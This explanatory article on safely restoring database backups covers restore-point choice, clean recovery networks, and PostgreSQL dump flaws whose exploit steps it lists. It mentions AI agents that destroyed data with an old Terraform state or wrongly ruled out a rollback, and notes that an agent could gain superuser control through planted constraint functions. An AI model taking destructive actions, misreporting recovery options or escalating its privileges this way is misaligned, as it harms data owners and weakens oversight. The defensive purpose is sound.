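|---|---|---|---|
| Standing write credential | The backup system, at any time | The backup system | Overwrite production on any day |
| Credential for one restore | The backup system, until the credential ends | The backup system | Send a bad copy, or misuse the login while it lasts |
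| Pull restore | Nobody | The backup system and production | Read every copy the credential covers, without deleting any |
| New environment | Nobody, though whoever controls the switch can replace the live database | The backup system, and the new server for the copy it receives | Prepare a bad replacement, which does no harm until somebody switches to it |

### Restoring also deletes

A restore replaces newer data with older data. Suppose an AI agent cleaning up the customer table mistakenly erases 200 delivery addresses at 3 p.m., and customers have placed 640 orders since the 2 a.m. backup. Restoring the whole database would bring back the 200 addresses but also delete the 640 orders.

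According to PostgreSQL's *pg_restore*, the restore program's `--clean` option drops existing database objects before recreating them, and combining it with `--create` drops the entire target database first. Rolling a ZFS file system back to an older snapshot can destroy copies as well as data, because it requires destroying every later snapshot.

Before any restore, the administrator should therefore save the current state, however damaged. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* recommends taking snapshots of affected cloud disks so that investigators can examine them later. The same snapshots would let the company reverse a mistaken restore. In the example, the administrator could then load the 2 a.m. copy into a separate database and copy back only the 200 addresses, leaving the new orders unchanged.

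Being allowed to restore over live data is close to being allowed to delete it. Someone who can restore a year-old copy over the live database can erase a year of orders without having permission to delete anything. Roles without permission to delete backups may still allow restores, as Azure's Backup Operator does, so the company should check where those restores can write.

### Who may order a restore

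An agent that has just made a mistake may try to undo it at once, but it may still misunderstand whatever it misunderstood before. The loss at DataTalks.Club began with a kind of restore, when the agent put back an old Terraform state file, while the agent at Replit wrongly ruled out a rollback. Restoring a database in place can also erase evidence of the original mistake if the log of changes is stored in that database.

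A company could let its agent order restores into an empty scratch database at any time. There the agent can compare old and new rows and prepare a list of corrections. A person who was not running the failed task should approve anything that changes live data. The approval request should include the date of the copy, its destination and the number of newer rows that would be lost. The restore program should calculate that number because the agent may get it wrong.

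After a break-in, the approval should cover reconnecting the restored system as well as the data. *Ransomware recovery tip*, a post on Veeam's community forum, suggests first recording approval from both the security staff and the application's owner. In a company with one engineer, the second approver could be the manager who keeps the sealed passphrase.

### What comes back with the data

A backup of a compromised machine includes the intruder's changes. A copy of a whole server may contain an extra SSH key or a scheduled job that lets the intruder back in. The UK Department for Education's guidance on removing ransomware lists backup volumes among the places to inspect for hidden access. The company's exports leave out such files, but they could still contain a false administrator account or a changed bank account number.

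A restore can also undo security work. Restoring a month-old copy of a server brings back the login of an employee who left last week, tokens revoked since the copy was made, and software without the latest fixes.

Databases also store program code alongside their rows, and loading a dump can run it. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8714* (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious superuser of the original server plant code in a dump. In its plain format, a dump is a text script for the psql client. psql passes SQL commands on to the database, but it carries out "meta-commands", which begin with a backslash, by itself. One of them runs any command on the machine where psql is running. The attack worked like this:

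1. An intruder with superuser control of the original server makes it send pg_dump some text that psql would read as a meta-command.
2. pg_dump writes the text into the script.
3. An administrator loads the script with psql, perhaps weeks later and on a clean machine.
4. psql runs the planted command under that administrator's operating-system account.

The PostgreSQL project rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and fixed it on 14 August 2025 in versions 17.6, 16.10, 15.14, 14.19 and 13.22. Earlier releases of PostgreSQL 13 through 17 are vulnerable. Dumps in PostgreSQL's other formats pose a risk only if someone uses pg_restore to turn them into a script.

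PostgreSQL's *Release 16.10* (2025) explains that the fix was meant to protect the person running psql from the source server. The target database still has to trust that server, because a restore usually runs SQL as a superuser. pg_dump now writes a `\restrict` command before any data from the source server, and psql refuses further meta-commands until a matching `\unrestrict`.

A year later, `\unrestrict` itself turned out to be enough for the same attack. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-18408* (2026) also has a score of 8.8 and lists fixes dated 13 August 2026 in versions 18.5, 17.11, 16.15, 15.19 and 14.24. PostgreSQL (2026) never shipped 18.5 because of a fault, so users of version 18 need 18.6. The notice lists no fix for version 13. According to PostgreSQL's August announcement, version 14 was due to stop receiving fixes on 12 November 2026.

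Updating does not fully protect the company. Dumps from before August 2025 contain no `\restrict` line, so they stay dangerous for as long as the store keeps them. More importantly, the company's database server makes its own export, so an intruder with full control of that server can write any text into the file and leave out the `\restrict` line. The fix helps when a separate, uncompromised machine runs pg_dump against a malicious server.

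### Code from ordinary users

An intruder may not need superuser rights. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8715* describes a related flaw in which an ordinary user of the original server could hide commands after a line break in an object's name. When an administrator restored the backup, the commands could run on the administrator's machine or as a superuser in the new database.

Sharma (2026), in *doc*, a message to PostgreSQL's developers, shows that ordinary users can also plant code without exploiting a flaw. PostgreSQL lets a table's owner set a rule that every row must satisfy, such as a price above zero, and the rule can call a function. As an ordinary user, Sharma created a rule whose function reported which user was running it. When a superuser restored the dump, PostgreSQL checked each row as it loaded, and the function reported `postgres`, the superuser. An AI agent with permission only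 to create functions and tables could use this method to gain full control of the restored database.

The manual's warning mentions only code chosen by the source's superusers, and Sharma proposed broadening it. According to the current PostgreSQL *pg_restore* page, restoring only part of a dump does not remove the danger. In *pgsql*, the note accompanying the 2025 fix, Bossart advises restoring dumps only from trusted servers or inspecting them first.

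Nobody can read through a 20 GB script by eye. After a break-in, the company could treat the whole dump as hostile:

1. An administrator loads it into a throwaway database on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.
2. The administrator exports the rows as CSV files, a plain table format with no commands in it.
3. On the new server, the administrator creates empty tables from the company's own reviewed definitions, which it keeps outside production.
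4. The new server imports the CSV files.

Any planted functions stay behind on the throwaway machine. False rows still get through, so somebody has to check the data separately.

### Trusting the newest copy

Chiu's *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) reviews the literature on how manufacturers recover from ransomware and identifies nine ways recovery fails. One is "backup over-trust", in which responders assume that the newest or most available backup is clean, complete and fit for use.

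Chiu's searches found 2,307 academic records, or 1,987 after removing duplicates. Reading titles and abstracts cut these to 835, and a further check left 342 core records and 427 background records. Chiu then added 28 government, company and incident sources, for a total of 797. The article cites 76 sources.

One author did the coding, and Chiu read full texts or original web pages only for the most important claims and some representative sources. Chiu says the counts show how many sources support a point, not how often the failure happens. The main support for backup over-trust comes from official guidance and studies of storage recovery. The review therefore gives good reasons to check a restore point but does not show how many factories have restored a contaminated one.

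Chiu recommends choosing a restore point based on evidence that it is clean, even if that means using an older copy. In one example, a factory rejects a recent backup of its production-scheduling system because it may be contaminated, and restores an older one that staff have verified. This can conflict with a company's recovery targets, which usually limit how long a restore may take and how much recent data the company may lose.

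### Choosing a restore point

After an honest mistake, the right copy to restore is normally the newest one from before the mistake. After a break-in, the company first has to work out when the intruder arrived, which may have been before the day the damage became visible. CISA warns that ransomware can be a sign of an earlier, unresolved compromise. It advises looking for the malware that let the attackers in, and only then rebuilding from backups.

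Intruders can remain in a system for a long time. Slaughter and May's *cyber updates for your radar* (2026) reports that Britain's data protection regulator fined South Staffordshire Water and its parent company £963,900 after a breach that exposed the personal data of 633,887 people. Among other things, the regulator criticised the more than 20 months that the intruders had spent in the systems. After an intrusion that long, a company that kept monthly backups for a year would have none from before the break-in.

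The company can still recover by restoring its programs and data from different dates. CISA recommends keeping up-to-date "golden images", which are ready-made installations of important systems, and offline copies of the templates that describe cloud resources. If the company reinstalls its software from these and imports the data rows without any code, it only needs to know when the intruder began to alter the data.

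Suppose somebody encrypts the orders on 20 November. Logs kept outside production show an unfamiliar login on the evening of the 8th. In tests, old orders match their known values in every copy up to the 14th and fail from the 15th. The company has two reasonable choices:

- The copy from 2 a.m. on 8 November predates the first known login but lacks about 12 days of orders.
- The copy from 2 a.m. on 14 November lacks only about six days, but the intruder had access for most of the week before it.

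The company could import the rows from the 14th and compare them with those from the 8th. Old orders rarely change, so staff can examine each difference. They can check the newer orders against the payment company's records. If staff later find an earlier login in the logs, they will have to repeat the comparison with an older copy.

The restored systems also have to be consistent with each other. If the orders date from the 14th and the stock database from the 20th, the website may offer goods that the company has already sold. Chiu recommends checking for this consistency, as well as the age of the copy, stolen credentials and any surviving malware.

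### What a checksum proves

A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. If the backup server records a checksum when the export arrives and gets the same value a month later, the copy has almost certainly not changed in between. This check can't detect changes made before the export arrived, so the encrypted copies in the RansomWeb attack would have passed it.

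Even an unaltered copy of good data can be unsafe to restore. *NIST just set the bar for OT recovery*, by the backup software vendor Macrium, gives the example of a program for an industrial controller. The program may match the original exactly and still be dangerous if the machinery has changed since the backup.

Checksums are useful against an intruder on the backup server only if the company stores them elsewhere, because anyone who can change both a backup and its recorded checksum can make them match.

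### Where to run a test restore

The company's nightly test restore runs whatever code production has put in the dump. If the test ran on the backup server, an intruder on production could plant a command in the dump, and the backup server would run it. The intruder could then reach the old copies without a credential for them.

The test should therefore run on a separate, disposable machine with no login to either system. That machine should receive one export, send back the results and have no other network access. If production encrypts its exports, one virtual machine can decrypt the file and pass it to another for loading, so that any code planted in the export never runs on the machine that holds the decryption key.

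Planted code could also send back a false "passed". It is safer for the test machine to return a sample of rows, which another machine compares with values the company recorded earlier. The rows sampled should change each night so that an intruder cannot prepare the right answers.

An automatic test doesn't show whether people can carry out a full recovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* reports that in July 2026 NCSC's Ralph B urged organisations to practise rebuilding systems from backups, and preferred realistic exercises to tabletop discussions. The company could time such an exercise to learn how long its customers would wait for a recovery.

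### Clean recovery environments

NCSC advises scanning backups for malware before restoring any files, because ransomware may have spread into the backups before anyone noticed it. CISA tells organisations to restore critical systems on a clean network and add only clean machines to it. A good backup is of little use if an intruder can reach the restored server and damage it again.

Some companies keep such a network ready. Google Cloud, which has a commercial interest in the idea, describes an "isolated recovery environment" that is physically and logically separate from production. It stores copies that nobody can change, and staff can check restored systems there while investigators examine the originals.

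The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (European Union (2022)), requires banks, insurers and other financial firms that restore backups on their own systems to use systems that are physically and logically segregated from the "source" system. The law does not define "source" system. Asked whether it meant production or the place where the backups are stored, EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, answered in *DORA038* that the restore should use systems with no direct connection to the main one. Restoring straight over a live production server seems hard to reconcile with that answer.

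For the company, a clean recovery after a break-in could go like this:

1. The backup administrator suspends pruning, and production's administrator disconnects the old servers without erasing them.
2. They build a separate network with new administrator accounts that have no link to the old ones.
3. They install the servers from trusted images and apply the latest fixes.
4. They import the chosen data as plain rows and check it.
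5. They replace every password, key and token that the old systems or the restored data contained.
6. A second person reviews the evidence and approves the switch.

CISA also places password resets after cleaning and rebuilding. An intruder still inside could otherwise capture the new passwords. Chiu suggests keeping a written record of where each copy came from, which tests it passed and what doubts remain, so that the person who approves the switch has more evidence than a working login page.

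The company can reopen before it has recovered every old order. NCSC's July guidance sets "minimum viable operations" as the first goal, with temporary workarounds if necessary. In Chiu's factory example, the plant restarts one production cell for 48 hours and makes a single family of products. The company could similarly reopen its website with an empty orders table and import the old orders once staff have checked them. It should start the new order numbers well above the highest old one so the two sets don't overlap.
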